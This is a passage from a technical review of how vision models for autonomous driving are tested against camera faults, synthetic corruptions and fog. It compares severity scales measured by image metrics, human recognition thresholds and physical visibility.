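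Recent driving studies often test models on either real conditions or synthetic corruptions, but not both. Mahin and colleagues tested detectors in real weather without synthetic corruptions. Richards tested vision-language models under synthetic changes but not in real weather, so his results cannot show whether the models with the most stable verdicts would also be the most stable in real rain.

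*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, checks its synthetic weather against real photographs. For rain and for snow, its designers chose two visual statistics that distinguish real photographs of that weather from clear ones. They required every severity level of the synthetic weather to lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real rain or snow images on these statistics, which rules out snow far denser than any in the photographs. The designers note that the check covers only appearance, and not whether the ranking of models carries over to real weather. Synthetic snow in the study by Agnihotri and colleagues looked wrong but still gave a good ranking of the models, so a realistic appearance is not necessary for a good ranking, and nobody has shown that it is sufficient.

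## Tests that inject known camera failures

Safety engineers can also derive a list of corruptions from the camera. They examine each component, list the ways it can fail, write a program that imitates each failure in good images, and measure how a vision system responds. This practice is called fault injection. The images are synthetic, as in ImageNet-C, but the list comes from a systematic analysis, as in CV-HAZOP. If a detector does badly, the engineers know which component to protect, and they can repeat the test with the same fault after changing the software.

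### A failure analysis of a car's camera

In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) used failure modes and effects analysis to study a car's front camera. They divided the camera into five components: the lens, the body, the image sensor, the Bayer filter (a mosaic of tiny red, green and blue filters that lets the sensor record colour) and the image signal processor, which turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture. For each component, they recorded the possible failures, their causes and their effects on the image. They then searched the literature for failures they had missed. The final list had 26 failures, and they simulated 15 of them in images.

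| Component | Failures they imitated | Failures they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | wrong brightness, blur, scratches or cracks, dirt, flare, rain | broken vibration reduction |
| Lens and body | condensation, ice | heat, sand, water, salt water, wind |
| Body | none | electrical overload |
| Bayer filter | missing filter | none |
| Image sensor | banding, dead pixels | bright lines, dust spots |
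| Image signal processor | colour fringes, raw colour mosaic, noise, lack of sharpness | no output, lens distortion |

The tests leave out failures that produce no image, have no single typical effect, look like another failure on the list or seem very rare in cars. They also omit lens distortion, because the test images did not come from a wide-angle camera. Blur, brightness, noise and ice have close counterparts in ImageNet-C, but scratches, colour fringes and flare do not. Flare does resemble an entry in the CV-HAZOP list, the ghost image of the aperture.

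Ceccarelli and Secci had no reference data, so they could not rank the failures by risk, which is the usual next step in such an analysis. Their list therefore gives no frequencies, and neither does the hazard catalogue.

### Losses in car detection

A Python library implements the 15 failures as 130 configurations, including 25 strengths of blur, ten of noise and ten of brightness, which range from a black image to an almost white one. The library imitates dirt, scratches, rain, ice and condensation by laying a picture over the photograph. The 36 pictures of dirt and 16 of scratches come from ActionVFX, a supplier of visual effects, rather than from soiled or damaged car cameras. A tester can repeat each configuration exactly, but it does not correspond to a measured amount of mud or water on a lens.

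Ceccarelli and Secci tested six detectors on street scenes from KITTI, using 480 images for the four single-camera detectors and 500 for the two stereo detectors. They measured average precision for cars, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least 70 per cent. In the stereo tests, only one of the two cameras failed. The table gives average precision as a percentage. For dirt, scratches and rain, it shows the average over all the pictures, with the worst result in brackets.

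| Detector | Cameras | Clean | Dirt | Scratches | Rain | Slight colour fringes | Strong colour fringes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastBox | 1 | 87 | 86 (78) | 83 (68) | 71 (38) | 23 | 7 |
| SqueezeDet | 1 | 86 | 84 (74) | 83 (69) | 67 (33) | 42 | 24 |
| SqueezeDet+ | 1 | 89 | 88 (78) | 87 (72) | 74 (41) | 53 | 30 |
| ResNet50 | 1 | 88 | 86 (78) | 82 (60) | 67 (21) | 56 | 34 |
| DSGN | 2 | 90 | 90 (88) | 89 (87) | 87 (81) | 58 | 24 |
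| Disp R-CNN | 2 | 90 | 90 (89) | 89 (81) | 84 (71) | 80 | 68 |

Colour fringes did far more damage than dirt or scratches. A lens bends light of different colours by slightly different amounts, an effect called chromatic aberration, and the image signal processor normally corrects it. If the correction fails, colour fringes appear around objects.

The effect on distance estimates was even greater. Both stereo detectors also predict three-dimensional boxes, which requires matching the two cameras' images. When one camera had slight fringes, the precision of these boxes fell from 71 to 1 per cent for DSGN and from 58 to 2 per cent for Disp R-CNN, although both still found many of the cars in the flat image. A benchmark that scores only flat boxes, as Cityscapes-C does, would not show most of this loss.

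Banding and up to 500 dead pixels had little effect, lowering no detector's score by more than about 4 points. Flare lowered SqueezeDet+ from 89 to 57 per cent but reduced the stereo detectors' scores by at most 13 points, perhaps because the second camera was unaffected.

Two of the most severe results may come from the way the program imitates the camera failure rather than from the failure itself. To imitate a raw colour mosaic, the program doubles the height and width of the image. Four detectors then scored zero and DSGN crashed, which Ceccarelli and Secci attribute to the larger image. Most detectors fell below 10 per cent in the test for a missing Bayer filter, where the program multiplies the red, green and blue values by 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11, the weights for converting colour to grey. Adding the three products gives a grey picture, but leaving them separate gives a dark, greenish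 one, and it is unclear from the description which picture the detectors received.

The results for dirt also differ from those on real images. Averaged over the 36 pictures, dirt reduced the detectors' precision by at most 3 per cent, and rain on the lens reduced it by 3 to 24 per cent. On WildDash 2, a dirty, wet or reflecting windscreen reduced the tested models' panoptic quality by 26 to 39 per cent. This gap is a good reason not to conclude from the injected images alone that dirt is harmless. It does not prove that the pictures of dirt are too mild, because the tasks and measures differ and WildDash 2 adds unfamiliar streets.

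Ceccarelli and Secci mostly tested one failure at a time, but they also tested the colour fringes combined with blur. When the fringes were slight, adding blur cut the precision of the single-camera detectors by roughly half or more. FastBox fell from 23 to 10 per cent and ResNet50 from 56 to 18, while DSGN barely changed. The results don't include the loss from the same blur alone, so it is unclear whether the combined loss is greater than the sum of the separate losses.

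*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* points out that the order in which such tests apply corruptions matters. Blurring a noisy image smooths the noise, whereas adding noise to a blurred image leaves the noise sharp. Analysing the camera by component helps determine the order, because light passes through the lens before it reaches the sensor. A program that imitates a badly focused camera in poor light should therefore apply blur before noise.

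### Driving with a failed camera

An engineer cannot tell from a lower detection score whether the car would crash, so Ceccarelli and Secci injected 17 of the configurations into CARLA, a driving simulator. The driving software uses one camera image of 384 by 160 pixels and the car's speed to plan a short path. It drove 150 routes with clean images and 150 with each failure, for a total of 2,700 runs and about 80 hours of simulated driving. A run ended when the car arrived, collided or ran out of time. They summarise this experiment from their earlier conference paper, which also reports additional runs.

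The car collided four times with clean images, five times with a single dead pixel and six times with banding. These differences are too small to separate from chance. The worst results came from a black image, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens, even though the developers had included blur and noise in the software's training. The car still completed some runs with a black image, because it can drive blindly down an empty straight road and arrive. Most collisions happened during turns.

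Driving results are hard to predict from detection scores. A broken lens, for example, lowered the detectors' scores by only 1 to 6 points on average but was one of the worst failures in the simulator. The difference may come from the task, since the driving software has to plan a path as well as find cars, but the choice of picture may matter more. The simulator test used only one picture of a broken lens, while the detection test used 16, the worst of which lowered ResNet50's score from 88 to 60 per cent.

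The failures also ranked differently by collisions than by unsuccessful runs. In some runs the car stopped to avoid another vehicle and never restarted, so it ran out of time without a collision. An operator may prefer this to a crash, but it counts as an unsuccessful run. Ceccarelli and Secci treat one borderline case inconsistently. They call the software robust to 200 dead pixels, about 0.3 per cent of the image, but later cite its collisions under that failure as evidence that small faults matter.

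In a production car, other sensors may make up for a failed camera. Tian, Ding and colleagues note in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) that systems such as Waymo's and Baidu's Apollo typically combine several sensors. The simulated car had only its camera and a speed reading, so its collisions do not show the crash risk of a car with lidar (a laser scanner).

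A car can also respond to a camera failure, for example by slowing down or stopping, if its software detects the failure. A black image is easy to recognise, so an undetected failure that halves a detector's accuracy could be more dangerous than one that turns the image black. In *Explicit Image Quality Detection Rules for Functional Safety in Computer Vision*, Ingibergsson, Kraft and Schultz (2017) proposed simple rules for detecting poor images and tried them on pictures from agriculture. Injected failures would be convenient for testing such rules, because the tester knows exactly which images are faulty.

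### Faults in the processor and the circuit board

A benchmark from 2024 goes further into the electronics. It applies 16 corruptions at five severity levels to MS COCO and BDD100K. Its designers based them on damage in three places:

- the camera, such as an obstructed lens, a damaged focus motor or a damaged sensor
- the image signal processor, such as wrong white balance, wrong gamma correction (the brightness curve) or faulty correction of bad pixels
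- the circuit board, such as memory errors, faulty synchronisation or a bad cable connection

The camera group also includes fog, which is a property of the air, not a camera fault. The altered version of MS COCO is called COCO-C, but Michaelis and colleagues had already given that name to their version with the ImageNet-C corruptions. Readers therefore have to check which COCO-C a score refers to.

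The designers tested twelve object detectors. Some propose regions and then classify them, some do both in one pass, and others use transformers, which are networks that relate all parts of an image to one another. Corruptions that changed colours were especially harmful, which fits the large losses from colour fringes in the KITTI test. High accuracy on clean images did not guarantee robustness, and existing methods for improving robustness had limited effect. Detectors without transformers were more likely to miss objects altogether.

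These results make it hard to tell whether camera faults are worse than the ImageNet-C corruptions. Michaelis and colleagues found that standard detectors fell to between 30 and 60 per cent of their original performance under those corruptions, but the 2024 benchmark reports a corruption error instead, so the figures are not directly comparable. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy* tested four newer detectors on the same MS COCO images under both kinds of corruption, and found that camera and system faults can cause abrupt failures unlike the losses from standard corruptions.

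That comparison used new programs written from the published descriptions, because the original code had no clear licence. Their images may differ from the originals. The list of measured faults also includes a broken sensor and leaves out faulty synchronisation.

The measurements show that a higher severity level does not always mean a larger dose. They include the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as an image departs further from the original. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $d$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two images, then

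$$\text{PSNR} = -20\log_{10} d \qquad\text{and}\qquad d = 10^{-\text{PSNR}/20}$$

For faulty gamma correction, the average PSNR at level 1 is 14.5 decibels, so $d$ is about 0.19, or 19 per cent of the brightness range. At levels 2 to 5, $d$ is about 3, 15, 22 and 27 per cent. Level 2 is by far the mildest, probably because its setting is close to the normal one. For the broken sensor, $d$ is about 11 per cent at every level. Wrong white balance changes the pixels by only 3 to 4 per cent even at its strongest. A tester can reproduce these faults exactly, but an average over the five levels is not an average over steadily increasing damage.

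### Seventy rendered hazards

A program that imitates a broken camera cannot add an unusual vehicle or a hidden pedestrian to the scene. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit with HazGT, which renders complete traffic scenes in the 3D engines Unity and Unreal. It offers 70 hazards in four categories: weather, traffic participants, road structure and traffic facilities. Bao's dataset on IEEE DataPort, *Comprehensively Evaluating the Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles Against Hazards*, contains the accompanying files.

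A Chinese report on scenarios for testing the safety of the intended functionality, meaning safety from dangers that arise even when no component is broken, describes external hazards that limit perception. They range from humidity to animals carrying goods. A tester can switch the animals' load on or off and raise humidity from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so tests can repeat a hazard in the scene at the same level.

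The researchers changed one hazard at a time and counted missed and false detections. They also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and modifies the scenes that best serve a testing goal, such as causing many errors. The search appears to vary all the settings in a category together, so it may find harmful combinations that tests of single hazards miss. A scene it finds can expose a weakness, but the search does not measure how often drivers would encounter that scene.

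Zhang and colleagues conclude in *Information Fusion* that the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN both have much room to improve, and that ChatGPT4 did slightly worse than YOLO. Bao deleted most of the images to save space but kept the first scene of each sub-experiment and error counts for individual hazards. The dataset also includes the simulator, so other researchers can render new scenes.

The researchers retrained YOLO on rendered hazards and report that such images help improve perception models. The training and test scenes come from the same simulator, so a gain on the test scenes could come partly from training on the same graphics. The dataset contains no real photographs of the same hazards, so it cannot be used to check whether the retrained detector also makes fewer errors on images from a real camera.

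## Measuring severity levels with image metrics and human judgement

Researchers often report results "at severity level 3", which treats level 3 noise and level 3 fog as equally severe. Agnihotri and colleagues, for example, used level 3 for all 15 corruptions. If the corruptions are not equally severe at the same level, a model's average over them depends heavily on how strong the designers happened to make each one. Some researchers have therefore measured severity from the corrupted images themselves, either with formulas that compare them with the originals or by asking people to recognise what they show.

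### The measured strength of 59 image operations

Becker, Weiss and colleagues, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, compared operations from three sources in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. They took 19 from ImageNet-C and its extensions, 24 from research on image quality, and the 16 camera and system faults of the 2024 benchmark. They applied each operation at five levels to 5,000 MS COCO images and measured the average difference from the clean images in three ways:

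- The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the pixel measure from the camera-fault results above.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and is 1 for identical images.
- Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images, and is 0 for identical images.

The table shows PSNR in decibels for eight of the ImageNet-C corruptions, along with their LPIPS at level 3. A lower PSNR or a higher LPIPS means a stronger change.

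| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | LPIPS, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 0.39 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 | 0.31 |
| Contrast | 16.9 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.9 | 0.34 |
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 | 0.51 |
| Elastic distortion | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 | 0.21 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6 | 23.6 | 22.2 | 21.4 | 20.7 | 0.43 |
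| Pixelation | 27.7 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 0.23 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 | 0.29 |

At level 3, frost has the lowest PSNR of all 19 operations and JPEG compression has the highest. Frost changes the pixels by about 33 per cent of the brightness range and JPEG compression by about 5 per cent. Even the strongest JPEG compression changes them by only 6 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the mildest frost.

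As with the camera faults, a higher level does not always mean a stronger corruption. Frost is milder at level 4 than at level 3 by PSNR and SSIM, but not by LPIPS. Elastic distortion is milder at levels 3 to 5 than at levels 1 and 2 by all three measures, so a detector that scores better at level 3 than at level 2 may have received easier images. Elastic distortion also moves the objects while the labelled boxes stay in place, so a detector can lose points for a correct box. Fog hardly changes between levels 3 and 4, which is consistent with the constants in its code.

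Two programs can also use the same name and level for different strengths. Gaussian blur at level 3 has a PSNR of 22.9 decibels in the ImageNet-C version and 27.4 in the version from image-quality research, which is about as mild as level 1 in ImageNet-C (27.5). The strengths differ because image-quality researchers space their levels so that people can tell them apart, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to stress classifiers.

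Becker and colleagues then measured how much accuracy YOLOv10 and three other detectors lost on the altered images. Besides reporting the abrupt failures under camera and system faults, they conclude that severity levels with the same number are not comparable across the sources. ImageNet-C operations generally do more harm than image-quality operations at the same level.

The measurements suggest a fault in the image-quality operations that weakens the second conclusion. Five of the 24, including impulse noise and colour shift, show no measurable change in PSNR at any level, so they could hardly have harmed a detector. Others show impossibly large changes. JPEG compression from this source has a PSNR of 0.5 decibels at level 5, which would mean that pixels typically change by about 95 per cent of the brightness range. No compression can do this to an ordinary photograph, because a mid-grey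 pixel can change by at most half the range. The most likely explanation is a programming error. The first conclusion does not depend on these figures, because the plausible values for blur and ImageNet-C support it.

Becker and colleagues' taxonomy assigns each operation a main cause and a main visible effect. The cause can be the environment, the sensor and optics, the processing and compression of the image, or its transfer through the system. The 11 effects include noise, blur and occlusion. The researchers combine causes and effects into 12 groups and, for example, move brightness from the weather family of ImageNet-C to a group for illumination. Separating cause from effect is useful for blur. Defocus depends on the aperture and the object's distance, motion blur depends on movement during the exposure, and smoothing by the image processor depends on none of these. A detector that copes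 with one kind of blur may fail on another that looks much the same. Becker and colleagues present the assignments as a convention, since some operations have several causes.

### Why a larger distortion can be easier

Becker and colleagues warn that their measures describe the strength of a distortion and do not predict how hard it makes the task. The AlexNet errors published with ImageNet-C support this warning. The brightness corruption changes pixels more than JPEG compression does at every severity level, and its PSNR falls from 21.7 to 9.4 decibels across the levels. Yet AlexNet misclassified fewer of the brightened images (56.5 per cent) than of the compressed ones (60.7 per cent). Brightening shifts many pixels in the same direction and leaves most shapes visible, whereas compression destroys fine detail. The PSNR values come from MS COCO and the errors from ImageNet, but the gap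 in PSNR is too large to be explained by the difference in photographs.

The measures also rank corruptions differently. Fog at level 3 is much stronger than Gaussian noise at level 1 by PSNR (12.3 against 22.3 decibels), but slightly weaker by LPIPS (0.31 against 0.33). SSIM doesn't help decide which is stronger, because its published values look inconsistent. The two versions of Gaussian blur have similar PSNR at level 5 (20.8 and 21.3 decibels) and similar LPIPS (0.54 and 0.49), but their losses of structural similarity are 0.03 and 0.39. Becker and colleagues may have calculated SSIM with different settings for the two sources.

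A designer who wants corruptions to be equally severe has to choose a measure of severity. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for stereo vision and motion estimation, uses SSIM. To save users work, it gives each corruption only one severity level, adjusted until SSIM reaches a set threshold. This keeps the corruptions similar in strength as measured by SSIM, but matching them by PSNR or LPIPS would have produced different settings and possibly a different ranking of models.

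*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) concludes that visual severity is also a weak predictor of difficulty for current models that answer questions about images. The study applied 42 corruptions at low, middle and high severity, plus seven simple changes such as flipping the image. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, nine models lost an average of 8.1 percentage points from frosted glass blur at low severity but only 1.6 points from strong darkening. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at high severity. These examples compare different corruptions, so they do not show that a stronger version of the same blur would be easier.

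Even two corruptions that look alike and have nearly the same PSNR can affect a model's accuracy differently. At level 3, PSNR is 15.8 decibels for Gaussian noise and 15.6 for shot noise. According to *SwordBench*, the image-and-text model CLIP loses accuracy noticeably from level 3 under Gaussian noise, but only from level 4 under shot noise.

### How much distortion people tolerate

Another way to set the severity scale is to measure how much distortion people can cope with. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) turned this into a requirement that image changes that do not affect people's answers should not affect vision software's answers either.

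They used the CV-HAZOP checklist to select the image operations, which makes their study one of the few to connect the two methods of testing. They kept the 954 of its 1,470 entries that a change to a single image could represent, then looked for matching entries for 50 operations from ImageNet-C and the software library Albumentations. Only five operations had no match, so the checklist did little to narrow the selection at this stage. Of the remaining 45, they kept the 31 whose strength could be varied continuously, then chose one operation per checklist entry, which left eight.

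The operations' own settings make a poor common scale, because their effect depends on the photograph. Brightening a dark image can make a car easier to see, while brightening a bright one can hide it. Hu and colleagues instead used visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the information in the original a viewer can still extract from the altered image. They define the visual change as

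$$\Delta_v = \max(0,\ 1-\text{VIF})$$

so 0 means no loss and 1 means that nothing is left. They also set it to 0 if a separate test finds the change invisible.

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each image appeared for 0.2 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant then chose between "car" and "not car". Limiting the viewing time makes the comparison with a neural network fairer. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers used 1,000 altered images for each operation and collected five answers per image, for a total of 80,000 answers including those for the originals.

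Hu and colleagues sorted the images into intervals of visual change and smoothed the results. The tolerance threshold is the point at which people's accuracy first falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals. The researchers also calculated a threshold for consistency, meaning whether people give the same answer as for the original, right or wrong. The last column gives the accuracy threshold for the tiny images of CIFAR-10, on which the researchers tested four of the operations.

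| Operation | Accuracy threshold, ImageNet | Consistency threshold, ImageNet | Accuracy threshold, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Shift of red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 | |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | |

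The thresholds on ImageNet range from 0.48 to 0.98, so visual change is an inexact measure of difficulty for people. For example, a visual change of 0.6 is harmless as blur but harmful as colour jitter. The thresholds are also lower for small images, and Hu and colleagues say that testers should not transfer them to a different kind of image.

The thresholds also depend on the number of answers, because a significance test can detect smaller drops with more data. If people recognise 95 per cent of the originals and there are 100 answers in an interval, accuracy has to fall to 90 per cent before the drop is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With 1,000 answers, a drop of just over 1 percentage point is enough. A larger experiment could therefore find lower thresholds for the same people and images. Defining the threshold as a fixed loss of accuracy, such as 2 percentage points, would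 avoid this.

On this scale, the strengths in ImageNet-C match human tolerance poorly. They go beyond the tolerated range for brightness but stop before its limit for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost. None of the 13 models Hu and colleagues tested met their requirements with 95 per cent confidence. The shortfalls on ImageNet were very small, partly because telling cars from other things is easy. ResNet-50, for example, dropped from 99.5 to 99.1 per cent under Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10 the largest drop was 8 points.

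Some models changed rank when tested across the whole range of corruption that humans tolerate. RLAT, a CIFAR-10 model, was the best of seven under the benchmark's JPEG compression, with 99.1 per cent accuracy. Within the human range, which includes stronger compression, it scored 94.4 per cent and shared fifth place, while the model in third place moved up to first with 97.0 per cent. The stronger compression widened the spread among the top six models, which had been within half a percentage point of each other on the benchmark. According to the paper's text, RLAT came last for every operation by the new measures, but in its results table RLAT is fifth for accuracy and first for consistency under JPEG compression.

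### From five levels to a continuous scale

Members of the same group replaced the five levels altogether. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, draw the setting of a corruption at random from its full range, apply it to an image and calculate the visual change. They sort the results into 40 bins, work out the accuracy in each, and fit a smooth curve $s(v)$ that can only fall as the visual change $v$ rises. The score is the area under the curve:

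$$R = \int_0^1 s(v)\,dv$$

An invented example shows how this can alter a comparison. Model A is right 90 per cent of the time up to a visual change of 0.5, and its accuracy then falls linearly to 10 per cent at 1. Model B's accuracy falls linearly from 80 per cent at 0 to 40 per cent at 1. Both models would average 50 per cent on a benchmark with images only in the upper half of the scale. Over the whole scale, A averages 70 per cent and B averages 60 per cent.

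ImageNet-C's images cover 59 per cent of the scale of visual change for brightness, 44 per cent for Gaussian noise and 33 per cent for motion blur. Almost all the noise images have a visual change above 0.5. Two versions of the NoisyMix model were nearly tied under Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, but one was clearly better on the continuous scale. The ranking of two models trained on repainted images also reversed between ImageNet-C and the continuous scale. Shen and colleagues therefore consider five preselected severity settings insufficient.

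Shen and colleagues weight all visual changes equally, which is as arbitrary as weighting the five severity levels equally. They mention that a tester could use other weights, for example by giving heavy snow more weight in the Arctic.

The group also collected human answers for 14 corruptions, this time from 7,718 people who chose between 16 categories. They used these to calculate a human-relative index:

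$$\text{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{\text{average lead of people over the model}}{\text{average human score}}$$

People's lead over the model counts as zero wherever the model does better. If people score 80 per cent on average and their average lead is 20 points, the index is 0.75. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.64 for median blur and 0.52 for frost. Further training on about 12,000 images corrupted in the same ways raised these scores to 0.83 and 0.69. A gain on the corruptions used in training is no evidence of a gain in real frost. Under Gaussian noise, none of the 21 networks matched people's accuracy over the whole scale, and the best three overtook people only at visual changes above 0.85, where people can hardly recognise anything.

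Human judgement is a limited guide to what is difficult for a network, because corruptions that are equally hard for people can differ in difficulty for a particular detector. People did about equally well under four kinds of noise, and also under five kinds of blur, so a designer relying on human performance could treat each group as a single corruption. But the networks reacted differently to noises that people could hardly tell apart, and most came closer to human performance under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise.

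VIF also works only for changes to pixels such as noise, blur and contrast, not for elastic distortion or other changes of shape. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used a diffusion model, which generates images from text, to make a continuous severity scale for more realistic scenes. They trained a small add-on to the model for each object category and each condition, such as snow. Increasing the strength of a snow add-on takes the same generated scene from light snowfall to an object covered in snow.

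This lets a tester find an image's failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier gets it wrong. If a classifier recognises a generated dog at strengths 0, 0.5 and 1 but not at 1.5, its failure point among these settings is 1.5. A carmaker could use the distribution of failure points to distinguish a model whose accuracy declines gradually from one whose accuracy drops sharply in moderate snow. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers under 14 conditions and report that the ranking of models can change with the strength, so a test at one strength could select the wrong model.

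Strong settings can also make the intended object disappear from the picture, so that a classifier that fails to name it has not really made a mistake. The researchers therefore use an automatic filter. In a check against manual labels, it caught 88 per cent of the images that no longer showed the right object and wrongly discarded 12 per cent of the good ones. The strength is a multiplier inside the image generator. Because each category has its own add-on, a strength of 1 may add more snow to a picture of a dog than to one of a car.

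### Comparison with the WildDash levels

WildDash's levels of "none", "low" and "high" are also human judgements, but its annotators judged how strongly a hazard affected the image, whereas Hu and Shen measured whether people could still recognise an object. The annotators applied the same rule to glare, snow on the road and a dirty windscreen, so the levels are meant to be comparable across hazards. Three levels are much coarser than a continuous curve, and a detector may still perform well on an image with a high-severity hazard.

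The annotators' method has a major practical advantage because it works on an ordinary photograph. PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and VIF all compare an image with a clean version of itself, and a dashcam picture of a snowy road has no such version. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest quality measures that need no reference. Annotators could also rate corrupted images by the WildDash rule, which would show whether they judge fog at level 3 to be low or high.

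Such ratings are useful only if different people give similar ones. It is unclear whether anyone measured how often two WildDash annotators chose the same level for the same image. Zendel's report that analysts read the same catalogue entry differently is a reason to doubt that the annotators agreed. Hu and colleagues had five answers per image, but they used them to calculate average accuracy. They also found that random subsets with 60 per cent of their images gave similar curves to the full set. This is weak evidence that the averages are stable, because each subset is part of the full set. It also does not measure agreement between individuals.

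The share of matching ratings would be a misleading measure for rare hazards. Suppose two annotators each rate 85 per cent of images "none", 10 per cent "low" and 5 per cent "high", and agree on 80 per cent of them. If they had assigned the levels at random in these proportions, they would still have agreed on 73.5 per cent (0.85² + 0.10² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

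$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.80-0.735}{1-0.735} \approx 0.25$$

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The annotators in this example agree only slightly more than chance would produce.

Inconsistent labels also make a hazard look less harmful than it is. Suppose a network's accuracy is 30 per cent on images without glare and 20 per cent on images with strong glare, a relative loss of 33 per cent. If a fifth of the images in each group belong in the other one, the measured accuracies are about 28 and 22 per cent, a relative loss of only 21 per cent.

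## Severity levels compared with physical conditions

Operators cannot tell from image metrics or human ratings how often a car will encounter level 3 fog. Weather stations record visibility in metres and rainfall in millimetres per hour, and camera datasheets list properties such as resolution and field of view. Testers can express severity levels in these units for some corruptions but not others. Where they can, they can look up in weather records how often each level occurs and check which levels a particular camera can produce.

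### Fog

Fog blocks part of the light that travels from an object to the camera, and it also scatters daylight, or airlight, into the lens. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, use the standard model of these two effects:

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + L\,\bigl(1-t(x)\bigr), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here $R(x)$ is the brightness of pixel $x$ in clear weather, $I(x)$ its brightness in fog, $L$ the airlight and $d(x)$ the distance to the object. The transmission $t(x)$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and the attenuation coefficient $\beta$ sets the density of the fog.

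Meteorological visibility is the distance at which transmission falls to 5 per cent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, visibility is about 3/β, where β is the attenuation coefficient. Fog, by definition, reduces visibility to less than 1 km, so β in fog is at least about 0.003 per metre.

With β = 0.02 per metre, the visibility is 150 m. The transmission is 82 per cent at 10 m, 37 per cent at 50 m and 14 per cent at 100 m. If a dark car has a brightness of 0.1 and the fog behind it 0.8, the fog reduces the difference between them from 0.7 to 0.26 when the car is 50 m away and to 0.09 when it is 100 m away.

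ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance, and the fog function in yamle's copy of the code does not even take distances as an input. With $P$ for the random cloud texture and $c$ for its strength, the result for an image that contains a pure white pixel is

$$\frac{R+cP}{1+c} = R\,\frac{1}{1+c} + P\left(1-\frac{1}{1+c}\right)$$

This is the standard fog model with a patchy airlight and the same transmission, $1/(1+c)$, for every pixel. In real fog, transmission depends on an object's distance, so each severity level corresponds to a different visibility at each distance. The table gives the visibility at which real fog would have the same transmission.

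| ImageNet-C level | Transmission (per cent) | Visibility for an object at 10 m | At 50 m | At 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33 m | 163 m | 327 m |
| 2 | 33 | 27 m | 136 m | 273 m |
| 3 and 4 | 29 | 24 m | 120 m | 239 m |
| 5 | 25 | 22 m | 108 m | 216 m |

The visibility that a fog level corresponds to depends on how far away the object is. At level 3, a cyclist 10 m away looks as faint as in extremely dense fog, while a lorry 100 m away looks as it would in much thinner fog. The levels also cover a narrow range of visibilities, only 163 to 108 m for an object at 50 m, so the test provides little evidence about light fog with a visibility of 500 m. Both problems may contribute to the weak correlation between scores on synthetic fog and on ACDC's real fog.

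Sakaridis and colleagues applied the standard model to Cityscapes to create Foggy Cityscapes, which has 550 refined images with detailed labels and another 20,000 without detailed labels. The main difficulty was estimating distances, because the stereo camera estimates supplied with Cityscapes have large holes and errors. The researchers discarded estimates that did not match between the two cameras and divided each image into small patches of similar colour. They then fitted a plane to each patch with enough reliable points and copied these planes to similar patches nearby.

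Distance errors matter because the transmission depends on the product of β and the distance. If a car's estimated distance is 100 m but its true distance is 50 m, the car gets fog of half the intended visibility. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Dense Foggy Scene* (2018) identifies another fault in Foggy Cityscapes, in which colour patterns on surfaces leak into the transmission and the fog appears to follow them. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids such errors by adding fog to computer-generated streets with known distances. Its five values of β, from 0.005 to 0.06 per metre, form a severity scale that a tester can compare with weather records, because they correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 m.

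A scale in metres still depends on the model's assumptions that the fog is uniform and the airlight is constant. Sakaridis and colleagues note that constant airlight is generally realistic only by day. Training on Foggy Cityscapes significantly improved networks' results on real foggy photographs, which is good evidence that the synthetic fog shares useful features with real fog, but not that both reduce performance equally at a visibility of 150 m.

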